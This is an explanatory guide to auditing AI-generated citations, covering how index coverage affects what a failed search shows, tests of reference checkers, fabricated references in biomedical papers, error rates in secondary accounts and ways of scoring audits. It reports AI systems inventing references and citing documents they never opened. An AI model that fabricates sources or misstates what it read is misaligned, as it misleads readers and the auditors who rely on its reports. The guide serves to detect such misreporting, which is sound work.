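Drotos and colleagues use the safest wording, that nobody knows how much of the world lichens cover. Finding out would take satellite data, ground surveys and modelling on a global scale.

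An auditor can make "no basis found" more convincing by obtaining documents they couldn't access before, following every reference rather than just the most promising one, and searching for earlier uses of the figure in other indexes and languages. People who were there may know what the documents leave out, as Larson did. Finding the text that someone misread also helps. In the 2001 encyclopedia, "nearly 80%" refers to ecoregions, so a mistake explains the biodiversity claim better than a lost global survey does.

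If the 2004 book had no footnote and the agency had no report, the auditor could write that neither the review nor the book gives a basis for the 31 percent figure. That finding would not show the true share of farm wells over the limit, which someone could learn only by testing the water.

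## What a failed search shows about whether a source exists

When an auditor can't find a reference, the probability that the AI invented it depends on how much of the relevant literature the search index covers and how often the AI invents references.

### How coverage changes the odds

Suppose an AI has written 1,000 references, 50 of them fabricated, and an auditor looks them all up in an index with 99 percent coverage. The index contains none of the fabricated references and is missing nine or ten of the 950 real documents, so about 84 percent of the references that the auditor can't find are fabricated. An index with 60 percent coverage is missing 380 of the real documents, so the auditor can't find 430 references, and only about 12 percent of those are fabricated.

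In general, if a share p of the references is fabricated and the index has coverage c, the probability that an unfound reference is fabricated is

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c))

The term (1 − p)(1 − c) is the share of references that are real but missing from the index.

| Share fabricated | 10% coverage | 60% coverage | 90% coverage | 99% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.6% | 1% | 5% | 33% |
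| 5% | 5.5% | 12% | 34% | 84% |
| 20% | 22% | 38% | 71% | 96% |

A reference that can't be found in an index is more likely to be fabricated than real only if fabricated references outnumber the real ones that the index lacks. A scholarly index might cover 10 percent of documents like the 1987 wells report. If 5 percent of an AI's references to such reports are fabricated, a failed search raises the probability of fabrication only from 5 to 5.5 percent, so the auditor learns almost nothing from it.

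The share of fabricated references varies widely. It was 0.7 percent for the models that Jeong tested with access to biomedical databases, while Naboulsi cites earlier work that found 55 percent for GPT-3.5 and 18 percent for GPT-4. In WKAR's *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references*, Emilia Marcyk, who heads reference services at Michigan State University Libraries, says that before ChatGPT she could be fairly certain that a citation someone sent her existed somewhere, even if it was hard to get. Because fabricated references were so rare then, a failed search usually meant a misprint or a gap in the catalogue.

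An auditor can estimate coverage by looking up references of the same kind that are known to be real. This also measures how often the search misses a document that the index contains, for example because the AI translated the title. If an index has 99 percent coverage but the search misses one in ten of its documents, the effective coverage is 89 percent. If 5 percent of references are fabricated, these misses lower the probability that an unfound reference is fabricated from 84 to 33 percent.

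### When a second index helps

Suppose the auditor searches a second index that also has 60 percent coverage. If its gaps are independent of the first index's gaps, only 16 percent of real documents are missing from both (40 percent of 40 percent). With 5 percent of references fabricated, a reference missing from both indexes has about a 25 percent chance of being fabricated, up from 12 percent after the first search. If both indexes lack the same documents, the probability stays at 12 percent.

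Scholarly indexes often share gaps. OpenAlex takes many of its records from Crossref, so a report with no DOI is likely to be missing from both. An auditor looking for the wells report would therefore learn more from a state library's catalogue or the agency's own list of publications than from another index of journal articles.

### Real court cases that a free archive lacks

*Who Checks the Citations?* tested what AI verifiers do when a real document is missing from their main database. It used 27,949 distinct citations from federal appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT's release. CourtListener, a free archive of case law, had no match for 2,854 of them, or about 10 percent. Most of those citations used numbers assigned by the commercial databases Westlaw and Lexis, so CourtListener may hold some of the opinions without those numbers.

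The test set included 132 of these unmatched citations. The researchers hadn't altered them and counted them all as correct, so flagging one as invented was a false positive.

| System | Citations wrongly flagged, of 132 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87 (65.9%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 82 (62.1%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 61 (46.2%) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 54 (40.9%) |
| GPT-5 | 33 (25.0%) |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 14 (about 11%) |

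GPT-5 withheld judgment on 88 of the citations it didn't flag. It confirmed 40 of those through other sources, such as court dockets and opinions that cited the same case, left 33 pending, and never checked the rest. The paper's counts don't account for 11 of the 132. Claude Code often searched for an opinion's content instead of its number, which can confirm that the case exists but not that the number is right.

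Gemini and GPT-5 both flagged every non-existent citation in the test, which was easier than it sounds because the researchers had invented them using law-report series that don't exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th". When CourtListener lacks a citation, a flag from Gemini is only weak evidence that the citation is invented. Gemini also flagged 66 percent of the real citations that CourtListener lacked, so its flag multiplies the odds of invention by only about 1.5, compared with four for a flag from GPT-5.

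Some searches ended because the system ran out of steps. Each system could take 30 steps per excerpt, and GPT-5 reached that limit on 29.5 percent of the excerpts. It looked up the same citation more than once in 39.7 percent. Finding the opinion didn't always help either, because 19.9 percent of the opinions the systems retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. GPT-5 caught only 52.8 percent of the wrong page references.

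In a separate experiment, the researchers asked eight ChatGPT models to draft legal documents. GPT-5.1 got 6.57 percent of its citations wrong, either inventing the case or attaching a real citation to the wrong case name. If CourtListener had none of these and 90 percent of the correct ones, about 41 percent of the GPT-5.1 citations that a search failed to find would be fabricated. The true share is probably lower, since a search would find some of the citations with the wrong name.

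Even a Westlaw subscription doesn't always settle whether a cited case exists. The researchers couldn't find a few of the old briefs' citations there, but they weren't confident that the cases didn't exist, so they didn't penalise a system for either answer.

An index can also be so sparse that a failed search gives no information about whether the source exists. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) checked an AI system's citations of statutes against an index built from citations in court decisions. The detector flagged 54 distinct citations as invented, and all 54 were real. Because every flag was wrong, the revised version of the paper concludes that the experiment gave no evidence about how many invented citations the detector would miss. It therefore rejects the first version's interpretation that the detector was cautious, flagging too much but never missing an invented citation.

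A fuller index produced only four flags. Two were confirmed to be invented, one was a real article that no court decision in the collection had cited, and one was unresolved. The reported hallucination rate, which had been 13 to 21 percent, fell to a fraction of a percent at most.

### Reference checkers and their false alarms

Several free tools look up every reference in a paper and flag the suspicious ones. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five of them on 104 references from three documents. They had checked the references by hand and found 71 sound and 33 with problems. Some of the 33 had wrong titles or DOIs, and others could not be verified.

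The last column of the table applies the tools' error rates to a reference list in which 5 percent of the entries have problems.

| Tool | Problems caught, of 33 | Sound references flagged, of 71 | Share of flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 9% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 9% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 10% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 5% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 9% |

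HalRef flagged sound references slightly more often than faulty ones, so in this test its flags were no better than chance. It is designed for papers in the format of one group of conferences, which may explain part of the result. Three documents are too few to rank the tools, but every tool flagged more than a quarter of the sound references. Badalova and Mayr attribute the errors partly to gaps in the databases and partly to programs that misread references in PDF files, and a search for a misread title will fail even if the database is complete.

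### Testing that a document doesn't exist

Naboulsi's study of why models fabricate citations includes 300 questions that no real source could answer. An overlooked source would have invalidated any of them, so he put each candidate question through two tests.

1. A program searched for the title in Crossref, OpenAlex, PubMed and CourtListener, allowing up to three single-character changes. It rejected the candidate if it found even a partial match.
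2. A model called SPECTER, which converts the text of a scientific paper into a list of numbers, compared the candidate with the top five results of a title search. The program rejected any candidate whose similarity to one of them reached 0.85, where 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction.

The second test can catch a real paper whose title differs too much for the first test to match, for example because someone has reworded it. Naboulsi calibrated it on 30 pairs of known near-duplicates and it recognised all of them, with a lowest similarity of 0.912. It also wrongly matched three of six pairs of papers that were related but different. For his purpose this is the safer mistake, because losing a good question does less harm than keeping one that has a real answer. An auditor could use the same threshold, since it errs towards assuming that the source exists.

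A test that succeeds in 30 out of 30 trials could still miss almost one duplicate in ten. The calibration also measured only whether the test recognises a document the search has already found. Both tests would classify a German report on wells as non-existent if none of the four databases contained it. This is less of a problem for Naboulsi's questions, which concern US federal case law and well-indexed scientific and medical literature, than it would be for grey literature.

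Marcyk says that nobody can prove a reference doesn't exist, but that when a search fails she can tell a patron, "If this were a real article, here's where I'd expect to find it". A failed search is stronger evidence against the existence of a journal article than of a single letter in an archive, because it is much clearer where the article should be.

### An audit that starts with the identifier

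Audits of millions of references need a rule that a program can apply. The obvious rule is to count every title the program can't find as fabricated. An audit of biomedical papers that Topaz, Roguin and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in May 2026 uses this rule, but only after other checks. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method.

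The program took references from 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central and compared each one with the record for its attached identifier. It filtered out mismatches that looked harmless, then searched for the remaining mismatched references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. It recorded a reference error if it found the title under a different identifier, and a fabrication if none of the four databases had the title. Among 97.1 million references, it counted 4,046 fabrications in 2,810 papers.

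Checking the identifier first protects well against coverage gaps, because an obscure but real article with the correct identifier never reaches the title search. If the audit had instead searched for all 97.1 million titles, and the four databases together lacked one real document in 1,000, it would have wrongly flagged about 97,000 real references. Only about 4 percent of its flags would have been right.

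The audit's reported precision is 91 percent, which implies that about 360 of the 4,046 references it counted as fabricated were not. If those errors were spread evenly over the papers, there would be about 1.5 per 10,000 papers. That is more than a third of the 2023 rate of about four per 10,000, but under 3 percent of the early 2026 rate of 56.9. A constant rate of false alarms therefore can't explain the increase, and removing them would make it proportionally larger.

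A real paper can still be counted as fabricated if it is missing from all four databases and someone has attached the wrong identifier to it. But the larger bias is probably towards undercounting. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes that the audit excluded references without a PubMed identifier and did not estimate what share of fabrications it caught. Badalova and Mayr say that references needed either a DOI or a PubMed identifier to be included. Either way, the audit left out more than a fifth of the 125.6 million references, and an invented article is especially likely to have no identifier.

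The audit doesn't show who invented the references. Topaz and colleagues mention uncritical use of AI, deliberate misconduct and paper mills, which sell ready-made research papers. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* adds that the researchers didn't rule out that changes in indexing contributed to the rise.

### An audit that subtracts the old failure rate

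Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central and the preprint collections arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN. They measured how often their search failed before language models were in wide use and counted only the increase after that, without trying to decide which references were fabricated.

Their program first looked for each title in a combined index from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which left 4.9 percent unmatched. A language model then removed references that didn't look academic, such as news stories, and a second attempt at extracting the titles recovered more matches. These steps cut the unmatched share to 1.54 percent. The program searched Google Scholar for the rest.

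The coverage formula shows why the subtraction works. If a share p of references is fabricated, the share that a search fails to match is

u = (1 − c) + pc

Before language models, the fabricated share of references, p, was close to zero, so the unmatched share was roughly 1 − c, where c is coverage. Subtracting that baseline from a later unmatched share leaves pc, which is almost the same as p when coverage is high. If the unmatched share was 1.0 percent in 2021 and 1.4 percent in 2025, about 0.4 percent of the references in 2025 would be fabricated. These would make up only 29 percent of the unmatched references, so any given unmatched reference would still be more likely real than fabricated.

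By August 2025, the estimated share of fabricated references was 0.21 percent in bioRxiv, 0.27 percent in PubMed Central, 0.39 percent in arXiv and 1.91 percent in SSRN. Zhao and colleagues project a total of 146,932 fabricated references for 2025, assuming the trends continued after August.

The method assumes that the indexes' coverage stays the same. Coverage can fall if indexes take time to add new papers or if authors start citing more documents that the indexes lack. If effective coverage of the references in bioRxiv had fallen by 0.2 percentage points, that alone would explain nearly all of the 0.21 percent estimate. The estimate for SSRN is much harder to explain this way. Across arXiv's subfields, the increase was larger where abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing. A fall in coverage would produce that pattern only if it were concentrated in the same subfields.

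Other features of the method lower the count. The program checks only titles, so it passes a reference with a real title and invented authors. It also accepts a title if Google Scholar shows several papers citing it, even without a record of the work itself. An invented reference that several authors have copied could therefore count as real. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that exist only because other papers cite them. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) quotes Topaz as saying that other papers already cite some of the fabricated references his team found. As citation-only entries accumulate, a successful search will become weaker evidence that a source exists.

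Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 fabricated references in PubMed Central in August 2025 alone, about twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found there in just over three years. Much of the gap probably comes from the identifier rule, which leaves out many fabrications that a title search would catch. Falling coverage could also have inflated the higher estimate. Auditors can be more confident in the sharp increase in fabricated references than in either count.

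### Smaller audits with checks by hand

When only a few hundred references are unmatched, people can examine each one. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), an audit of 17,842 papers from language-technology conferences, treats unmatched titles only as possible hallucinations. The researchers checked the original PDF, in case a program had misread the title, and then searched the web. If they still couldn't identify the work, they labelled the reference as hallucinated. This process removes many false alarms, but the final decision still depends on a failed search.

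*Testing Our Foundations* (2026) uses a stricter rule for papers on computing education. Semantic Scholar had no title match for 239 references that seemed to cite publications in the field. The researchers counted a reference as hallucinated only if repeated manual searches failed and it contained verifiably false details. A reference that merely lacked an author or a journal didn't count if someone could identify the work.

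*Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, a test of AI advice on orthodontics, distinguishes a completed search that returned nothing from a request that failed. For responses in which the program had verified no citations, the researchers looked up every DOI again in two places. They recorded a DOI as absent only if both returned a definite 404, and they first tested the procedure on five DOIs they knew were real. Two 404s are stronger evidence than a title that can't be found or a web address with no copy in the Wayback Machine, because every working DOI has to be registered, but they still show only that the DOI is wrong.

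### Positive signs of fabrication

False details in a reference can be stronger evidence that the source does not exist than any number of failed searches. Each false detail also has innocent explanations that the auditor should rule out.

| Sign | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|
| The DOI or PubMed number belongs to another paper | Someone attached the wrong number to a real paper |
| Another article occupies the cited pages | The volume or year is wrong, or the journal restarts its page numbers with each issue |
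| The number lies beyond the end of a complete series | A misprint, or a different edition or numbering |
| The named author denies writing it | The author shares a name with someone else, or the AI credited a real work to the wrong person |

*Who Checks the Citations?* describes a model that cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas" at page 348 of volume 995 of the *Federal Reporter*, second series, where a different case, *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*, appears. Lawyers make similar mistakes without AI. While testing GPT-5, the researchers found more than ten typing errors in the old briefs, including a citation to volume 216 that should have been to volume 276. An auditor should therefore try similar volume numbers, years and spellings before deciding that a case is invented.

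A failed search can be more conclusive when the cited number is beyond the end of a series. One of the two invented citations that *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* confirmed was to article 393 of a housing code that ends at article 193. The registry of statutes had no gaps near the end of the code, so missing coverage couldn't explain the result. The number might be a typing error for 193, but the auditor can test that by reading article 193. If that article doesn't support the claim either, a typing error becomes a poor explanation.

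A wrong identifier is a strong sign of fabrication, but may not be a common one. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports Ansari's analysis of 100 verified fabrications: 66 were invented outright, 27 were real references with some details corrupted, and only four were cases of "identifier hijacking", which presumably means attaching a real identifier to the wrong reference. The paper considers authorship the most useful detail to compare. If a search finds the title with completely different authors, the AI may have combined parts of several references.

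A single error in a reference is weak evidence that the source doesn't exist, because such errors are common. According to CIDRAP, Topaz and colleagues cite systematic reviews in which about one in four references in medical journals had an error. A wrong year is therefore hardly suspicious, but it is much harder to explain as carelessness when the DOI, page range and author all lead to different papers.

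An auditor can sometimes find out whether a source exists by emailing its named author. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes an editorial in which at least nine of 31 references were to nonexistent articles or had the wrong journal or authors. Some credited real scholars with articles they hadn't written. A scholar can usually confirm whether they wrote an article, but a denial shows only that they didn't write it, so the auditor should also ask the journal whether it published the article under another name.

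A reference that a search fails to find is more likely to be fabricated if other references in the same document are. In Topaz and colleagues' audit, 18 of the 30 references checked in one urology paper were fabricated. If an auditor had already found that 60 percent of an AI report's references were fabricated, another reference missing from an index with 60 percent coverage would have a 79 percent chance of being fabricated, compared with 12 percent if only 5 percent were. Auditors usually won't have such a cluster to help them, since about nine in ten of the affected papers in the audit had only one or two fabricated references.

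The auditor can combine these signs with the failed search. Suppose 5 percent of references are fabricated, the index covers 60 percent of real references, and a DOI that belongs to another paper is 20 times as common among fabricated references as among real ones. The failed search alone puts the probability of fabrication at about 12 percent, and finding such a DOI raises it to about 72 percent. A second sign of the same strength, such as a different article on the cited pages, would raise it to about 98 percent if the two signs were independent. They would not be independent if a single mistake, such as copying the details from the next entry in a bibliography, had produced both.

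## What can be concluded when only a secondary account can be read

Sometimes the auditor knows that a document is real but can read only what others wrote about it. Suppose the state library's catalogue lists the 1987 wells report, but the library has lost its copy. The auditor can still read the 2004 book and the 2021 review, which both give 31 percent. How strongly this suggests that the report gives the same figure depends on how accurately authors describe what they cite and on whether the two authors got the number independently.

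### How often citations misstate their source

The best measurements of how accurately articles report their sources come from medicine, where researchers have checked whether the sources cited in published articles support the sentences that cite them. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) combined 28 such studies, covering 7,321 references. An estimated 11.9 percent of references had a major error, meaning that the source didn't support the claim at all, and 11.5 percent had a minor one. The estimated total was 25.4 percent, or 21.5 percent without indirect references, such as citing a review article for a finding that the review took from elsewhere.

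An early study gives examples of major and minor errors. One article stated that memory span is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome but cited a source that never mentions the syndrome, which is a major error. Another reported "42 patients" where the source had 42 abscesses in 40 patients, which is a minor error.

Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 studies and 32,074 quotations, their term for individual citations in the text. They estimated a total error rate of 16.9 percent, with 8.0 percent major and 7.8 percent minor errors. These rates were lower than the ones they had reported ten years earlier because the update calculated errors per citation instead of per reference. Articles cite each reference about 1.56 times on average, so 25 errors among 100 references make a rate of 25 percent per reference and 16 percent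 per citation. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated the 28 older studies per citation, they got 17.0 percent, and they found no trend over four decades. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, had already made a similar correction and arrived at 14.5 percent.

The new figure may be somewhat low. Baethge and Jergas had to estimate the number of citations for 22 of the 46 studies, and those studies averaged 12.7 percent, compared with 21.5 percent for the other 24.

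A claim can become broader the first time someone repeats it. Schneider quotes a speech in which the journal editor Holden Thorp said that 17 percent of citations "in the general literature" misrepresent the findings of the cited paper, and points readers to the 2025 meta-analysis. If Thorp meant that study, the number is right, but the study covers only medicine, and its total includes minor errors and indirect references.

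These averages may not apply to the documents an auditor has to rely on. Most of the studies checked citations in original research articles, and few checked reviews. The rates for a single well-known paper can also be far from the average. Jergas and Baethge set aside three studies that each checked citations of one paper, because someone may have picked the paper for being misquoted. In those studies, between 12 and 59 percent of the citations had problems.

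### What survives three links

The major and minor error rates in the update add up to about 16 percent, so 0.85 is a reasonable round figure for the probability that one author reports another faithfully. The wells claim was passed on three times, from the report to the book, then to the review and then to the AI. If errors at the three steps are independent, the probability that the claim was reported faithfully every time is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.61. If only major errors count, the probability is 0.92 for each step and 0.78 for all three.

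The auditor can improve these odds without finding the report, because every document that the auditor reads removes a link from the calculation.

| Earliest document read | Links still unchecked | Intact, at 0.85 per link | No major error, at 0.92 per link |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only the AI's text | 3 | 61% | 78% |
| The 2021 review | 2 | 72% | 85% |
| The 2004 book | 1 | 85% | 92% |

The first row is probably too generous, because AI systems misreport sources more often than medical authors do. In the test by Onweller and colleagues, sources supported at most 77 percent of the claims. That link is also the easiest to check, since the auditor only has to open the review.

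### When two accounts agree

Suppose two authors each read the 1987 report, and each gets the figure wrong 15 percent of the time, independently. Both are right with probability 0.7225 and both wrong with probability 0.0225. If two authors who are both wrong give the same wrong figure one time in ten, they agree on an error with probability 0.00225. Once the auditor sees that they agree, the probability that they are right is

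0.7225 / (0.7225 + 0.00225) ≈ 0.997

If one author copied the other, they would agree whatever the report said, so the probability stays at 0.85. An auditor who initially thinks copying is as likely as not should put the probability at about 0.91. In the wells example, the review cites the book for its figure, so the two count as one account. The AI's sentence adds no evidence either if the AI got the figure from the review.

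The 99.7 percent applies to a number, which an author can get wrong in many ways, but independent authors can easily drop the same qualification. Summaries leave out details, as happened with Porter and Jick's letter on opioids, so two authors might each shorten "shallow wells in two counties" to "wells" without copying each other. Agreement between independent accounts can therefore make the figure nearly certain but provide little evidence about which wells it describes.

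### Signs that one account copied another

Shared mistakes are the best evidence of copying. In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury (2003) studied misprints in references to a 1973 physics paper with about 4,300 citations. They found 196 misprints, of which only 45 were distinct, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times. Anyone who repeated an earlier misprint had presumably copied the reference, so even if everyone who made a new misprint had consulted the paper, they would account for only 45 of the 196, or 23 percent.

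To refine this figure, Simkin and Roychowdhury modelled how misprints spread. In their model, each new author finds the paper in the reference list of a random earlier article, then either consults the original or copies the reference, with a small chance of adding a new misprint. Each misprint recurs more often when authors consult the original less often. Depending on the assumptions, the model gives the share of citers who read the paper as 22 or 17 percent, which they summarise as about 20 percent. They count anyone who consulted the original or a trusted database as a reader.

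A copied reference doesn't prove that the author never read the paper. Simkin and Roychowdhury reply that anyone who used a faulty reference to find the original would probably notice the fault. Their reply is less convincing today, when a reader can open a paper from a link and let software fill in the reference, as the wrong AugMix title from OpenReview's "cite" button shows. Other estimates of copying vary widely. The pair's later paper, *Theory of citing* (2011), reports that Hoerman and Nowicke found six copied citations out of seven, while Broadus found 23 percent among 148 papers. It argues that Broadus's figure is too low because he assumed that people could have copied only from one famous book. Hoerman and Nowicke's seven citations are too few to outweigh Broadus's figure, so the true share remains uncertain.

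Simkin and Roychowdhury also overstate how unlikely a coincidence is. They write that a four-digit page number with one wrong digit can take 10,000 forms, but it can take only 36, because each of the four digits can be wrong in nine ways. Coincidence is still a poor explanation. New misprints appeared in about 1 percent of the citations, so even if all of them were single-digit errors of this kind and equally likely, an author working independently would make a particular one only about once in 3,400 citations.

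Shared wording is weaker evidence of copying among secondary accounts when the auditor hasn't seen the original, because both accounts may have quoted it. A shared phrase that is unlikely to be in the original is stronger evidence. The agency sampled shallow wells in two counties, so the original is unlikely to describe them as "farm wells across the state". If two accounts both use that phrase, one probably took it from the other or both took it from a third.

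Rounding can help show whether one secondary account took its figure from another. The agency's 128 wells out of 412 is 31.07 percent. If the book gives "31 percent" and a separate article gives "31.1 percent", the article's author can't have got the extra digit from the book. An account that gives the counts probably comes from someone who saw the report or a full description of it. But if a magazine wrote "about a third" and a later article gives "33 percent", the later author probably converted the magazine's words into a number.

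### Rules in scholarship, on Wikipedia and in court

The American Psychological Association's manual, quoted in Douglas College's *APA (7th ed.) Citation Style Guide*, tells writers to cite secondary accounts "sparingly". The reason, according to Newman University's *Sources that are cited in another source (secondary referencing)*, is that the writer is relying on someone else's interpretation.

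Citation styles differ in what they disclose. In the APA example from Los Angeles Harbor College, a writer who knows Rabbitt's 1982 work only through Lyon and colleagues writes "Rabbitt, 1982, as cited in Lyon et al., 2014" and lists only Lyon's work at the end. A verifier that reads only the reference list would miss that the claim came from Rabbitt. According to Geneva Graduate Institute's *Secondary Referencing*, Chicago style names both works and uses "quoted in" for the original's exact words and "cited in" for a paraphrase. Auditors should adopt this distinction, because an exact quotation keeps hedges that a paraphrase may lose. MLA's "qtd. in" doesn't reliably signal an exact quotation, since the example in UWCSEA's *How do I cite a source that I read about in another* uses it for a paraphrase.

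Wikipedia's verifiability policy tells editors not to reject a reliable source because it is costly or hard to reach, and suggests asking someone else to check it. Editors can request such a check with the tag "verification needed", and use "failed verification" to mark text that the source does not support. Auditors also need to distinguish a source that exists but hasn't been read from one that doesn't support the claim. The policy also bars editors from citing a Wikipedia article as a source. They must confirm that the article's own sources support the content, and then cite those directly.

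It is reasonable to accept an editor's account of a rare book if the editor has probably seen the book. An AI's account doesn't warrant the same trust, because AI often cites documents it never opened.

US courts are stricter by default. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party who wants to prove what a document says must normally produce the original or a reliable duplicate. The requirement covers only the document's contents, so a party can prove a payment without the receipt, according to the drafting committee's notes in the U.S. Code's *Rule 1002. Requirement of the Original* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2015). Likewise, someone who tested the wells in 1987 could testify about the nitrate without producing the report, but that testimony would not prove what the report says.

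Rule 1004 admits other evidence of the contents in four situations:

- All the originals are lost or destroyed, and the party offering the evidence didn't cause this in bad faith.
- No available judicial process can obtain an original.
- The opposing party had control of the original, knew that its contents would be at issue and failed to produce it.
- The document isn't closely related to a controlling issue.

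UNC School of Government's *Other Evidence of Contents*, a guide to North Carolina's parallel rule, explains that a party must make a reasonable effort to get the original before relying on other evidence, and that even "extreme expense and inconvenience" don't make it unobtainable. By that standard, a $40 paywall would not excuse an auditor from reading the 2021 review.

The federal rules on hearsay, which broadly means statements made outside court and offered as proof of what they assert, also test each link in a chain separately. When one such statement reports another, each must qualify for an exception. In other respects the rules are a poor model for audits. They recognise no "degrees" of secondary evidence, as the Hawaii State Legislature's *Rule 1004 Commentary* notes, so a witness's memory of a letter is as admissible as a draft of it. A jury may still decide that the admitted evidence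 doesn't reflect the document accurately, or that the document never existed. An auditor has to decide both what to admit and how far to trust it, and should give more weight to a long quotation with a page number than to a passing paraphrase.

### Accepting the account or withholding the verdict

The case for accepting a good secondary account is that most are right. Even at the higher 2015 rate, nearly nine in ten citations had no major error, and two independent accounts of the same figure are much more reliable than one. Some originals are permanently lost, and an auditor who accepts only originals could never reach a conclusion about them, however many careful people had described them.

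The argument for withholding the verdict "supported" is that readers will take it to mean someone compared the claim with the source. Secondary accounts are most likely to omit details such as the season and the type of well, which an AI's broad sentence is also most likely to get wrong. The AI may have read the same review as the auditor, in which case their agreement shows only that the AI copied correctly. Auditors also often encounter well-known figures, which authors have had the most chances to copy from each other.

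Withholding the verdict is the better rule. The 1987 report stays labeled "exists but unread", however many other documents describe it. The evidence from the book should appear beside that label so that readers can use it. Someone writing a short history of farm wells might reasonably repeat the figure and credit the book, but a county deciding whether to close wells should find the report or test the water.

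The same rule applies when a secondary account contradicts the AI. If the book gave 13 percent and the AI attributed 31 percent to the report, the AI might be wrong, or the book might have the digits reversed. The auditor would still mark the report "exists but unread" and record the conflict.

### Wording the conclusion

A good conclusion names the document that the auditor read and makes it the subject of the sentence.

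| What the auditor has | Wording |
|---|---|
| The review only | "The 2021 review gives 31 percent and cites a 2004 book. We have not read the book." |
| The book, which paraphrases the report | "The 2004 book attributes the figure of 31 percent to a 1987 agency report. The state library lists the report, but we have not read it." |
| A book that quotes the report | "The 2004 book quotes the 1987 report as giving 31 percent 'of sampled wells'. We have not seen the rest of the passage." |
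| Two accounts that seem independent | "Two authors who appear to have read the 1987 report both give 31 percent. Neither states which wells the agency sampled." |
| Two accounts with a shared misprint | "Both articles give 31 percent, but they share a wrong page number, so we treat them as one account." |

Writing "The 1987 report found 31 percent" would be wrong in all five cases, even with a footnote to the book, because it implies that someone checked the report.

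When an AI cites an original it did not read, the citation should be corrected to name the secondary account it did read. Suppose the AI wrote "About 31 percent of farm wells exceed the nitrate limit" and cited a state agency's 1987 report, but according to its logs it opened only a 2004 book by Miller. A corrected sentence would be "According to Miller (2004), a 1987 state agency report found that about 31 percent of farm wells exceeded the nitrate limit." The past tense is needed because nobody in this chain has tested a well since 1987. In APA style, the in-text citation would be "State agency, 1987, as cited in Miller, 2004", with only Miller in the reference list.

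If the AI opened only the 2021 review, which names Miller's book but not the 1987 report, the reference should be "Miller, 2004, as cited in" the review. The sentence should not name the agency until someone has seen the footnote in the book. Without logs, the auditor doesn't know where the AI got the figure and shouldn't write "as cited in Miller", which would imply that the AI read the book. The auditor can still cite the book instead of the report if a note makes clear who read it: "The AI cited the 1987 report. We could not obtain it and found the figure in Miller (2004), page 143."

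## How unread sources affect audit scores

An auditor checking one claim can mark its source "exists but unread" and give the reason. An evaluator scoring an AI on hundreds of claims also has to decide whether to count unread sources as failures, exclude them from the score or report them separately.

Suppose an AI makes 100 claims with one source each. The verifier opens 70 sources, and 63 of those support their claims. If the evaluator drops the 30 unread sources, the score is 63 out of 70, or 90 percent. If the evaluator counts them as failures, the score is 63 percent. If the evaluator reports them separately, the result is 63 claims supported, 7 not supported and 30 with unread sources.

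### The lowest and highest possible scores

The true rate of support is 63 percent if none of the unread sources support their claims and 93 percent if all of them do. In general, if the verifier reads r of n sources and s of them support their claims, the true rate lies between

s / n and (s + n − r) / n

The distance between the two limits is the share of sources that nobody read. Statisticians call these limits worst-case bounds. The economist Charles Manski developed them for problems with missing data, such as surveys that some people don't answer. They require no assumption about the unread sources, only that the verdicts on the others are correct. A larger audit doesn't narrow the range. With 10,000 claims and 3,000 unread sources, it would still be 63 to 93 percent.

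Reading more of the sources narrows the range of possible true rates. If a librarian obtains 15 of the 30 missing sources and 9 support their claims, the true rate is between 72 and 87 percent. If the librarian chose the 15 at random, the best estimate is that 18 of the 30 support their claims, which gives 81 percent overall.

### Why unread sources aren't a random sample

Dropping unread sources gives an accurate audit score only if they support the claims attributed to them as often as the other sources do. They often won't, because whether an auditor can reach a source is related to its subject, its age and whether it exists.

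Mocan and colleagues obtained 86 percent of references in computer science and physics but 35 percent in biomedicine. Suppose an AI makes 100 claims in each group, and the sources support 90 percent of the claims in the first group and 60 percent in the second, so the true support rate is 75 percent. A verifier with the same access would read 86 sources from the first group and 35 from the second. Excluding the claims with unread sources would raise the measured rate to about 81 percent, because most of the readable sources come from the group where the AI does better.

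An invented source can't support a claim, so unread sources should score badly if many of them are invented. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, tested five models on medical questions. The four without web access gave working addresses only 40 to 70 percent of the time. The Wayback Machine had copies of at most 6.5 percent of the failed addresses sampled from any model. Even allowing for gaps in the archive, most of those addresses were probably invented, so counting them as failures was roughly right.

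For an AI that searches the web, more of the unread sources are likely to be real pages behind a paywall or a block. The AI may have read them through a licence or a search index, or it may have seen only a snippet and guessed the rest, and an auditor who is refused access can't tell which.

### Evaluations that count unread sources as failures

In *Cited but Not Verified* (May 2026), Onweller and colleagues had 14 models write cited reports answering research questions drawn from a set of 130. Each citation had to pass three tests: whether the link works, whether the page is about the same subject as the claim, and whether it supports the claim's facts. A link scores 0 if the request times out, returns an error or runs into a paywall or bot check. A claim scores 0 for factual support if the page contradicts it, omits it or leaves the judge uncertain.

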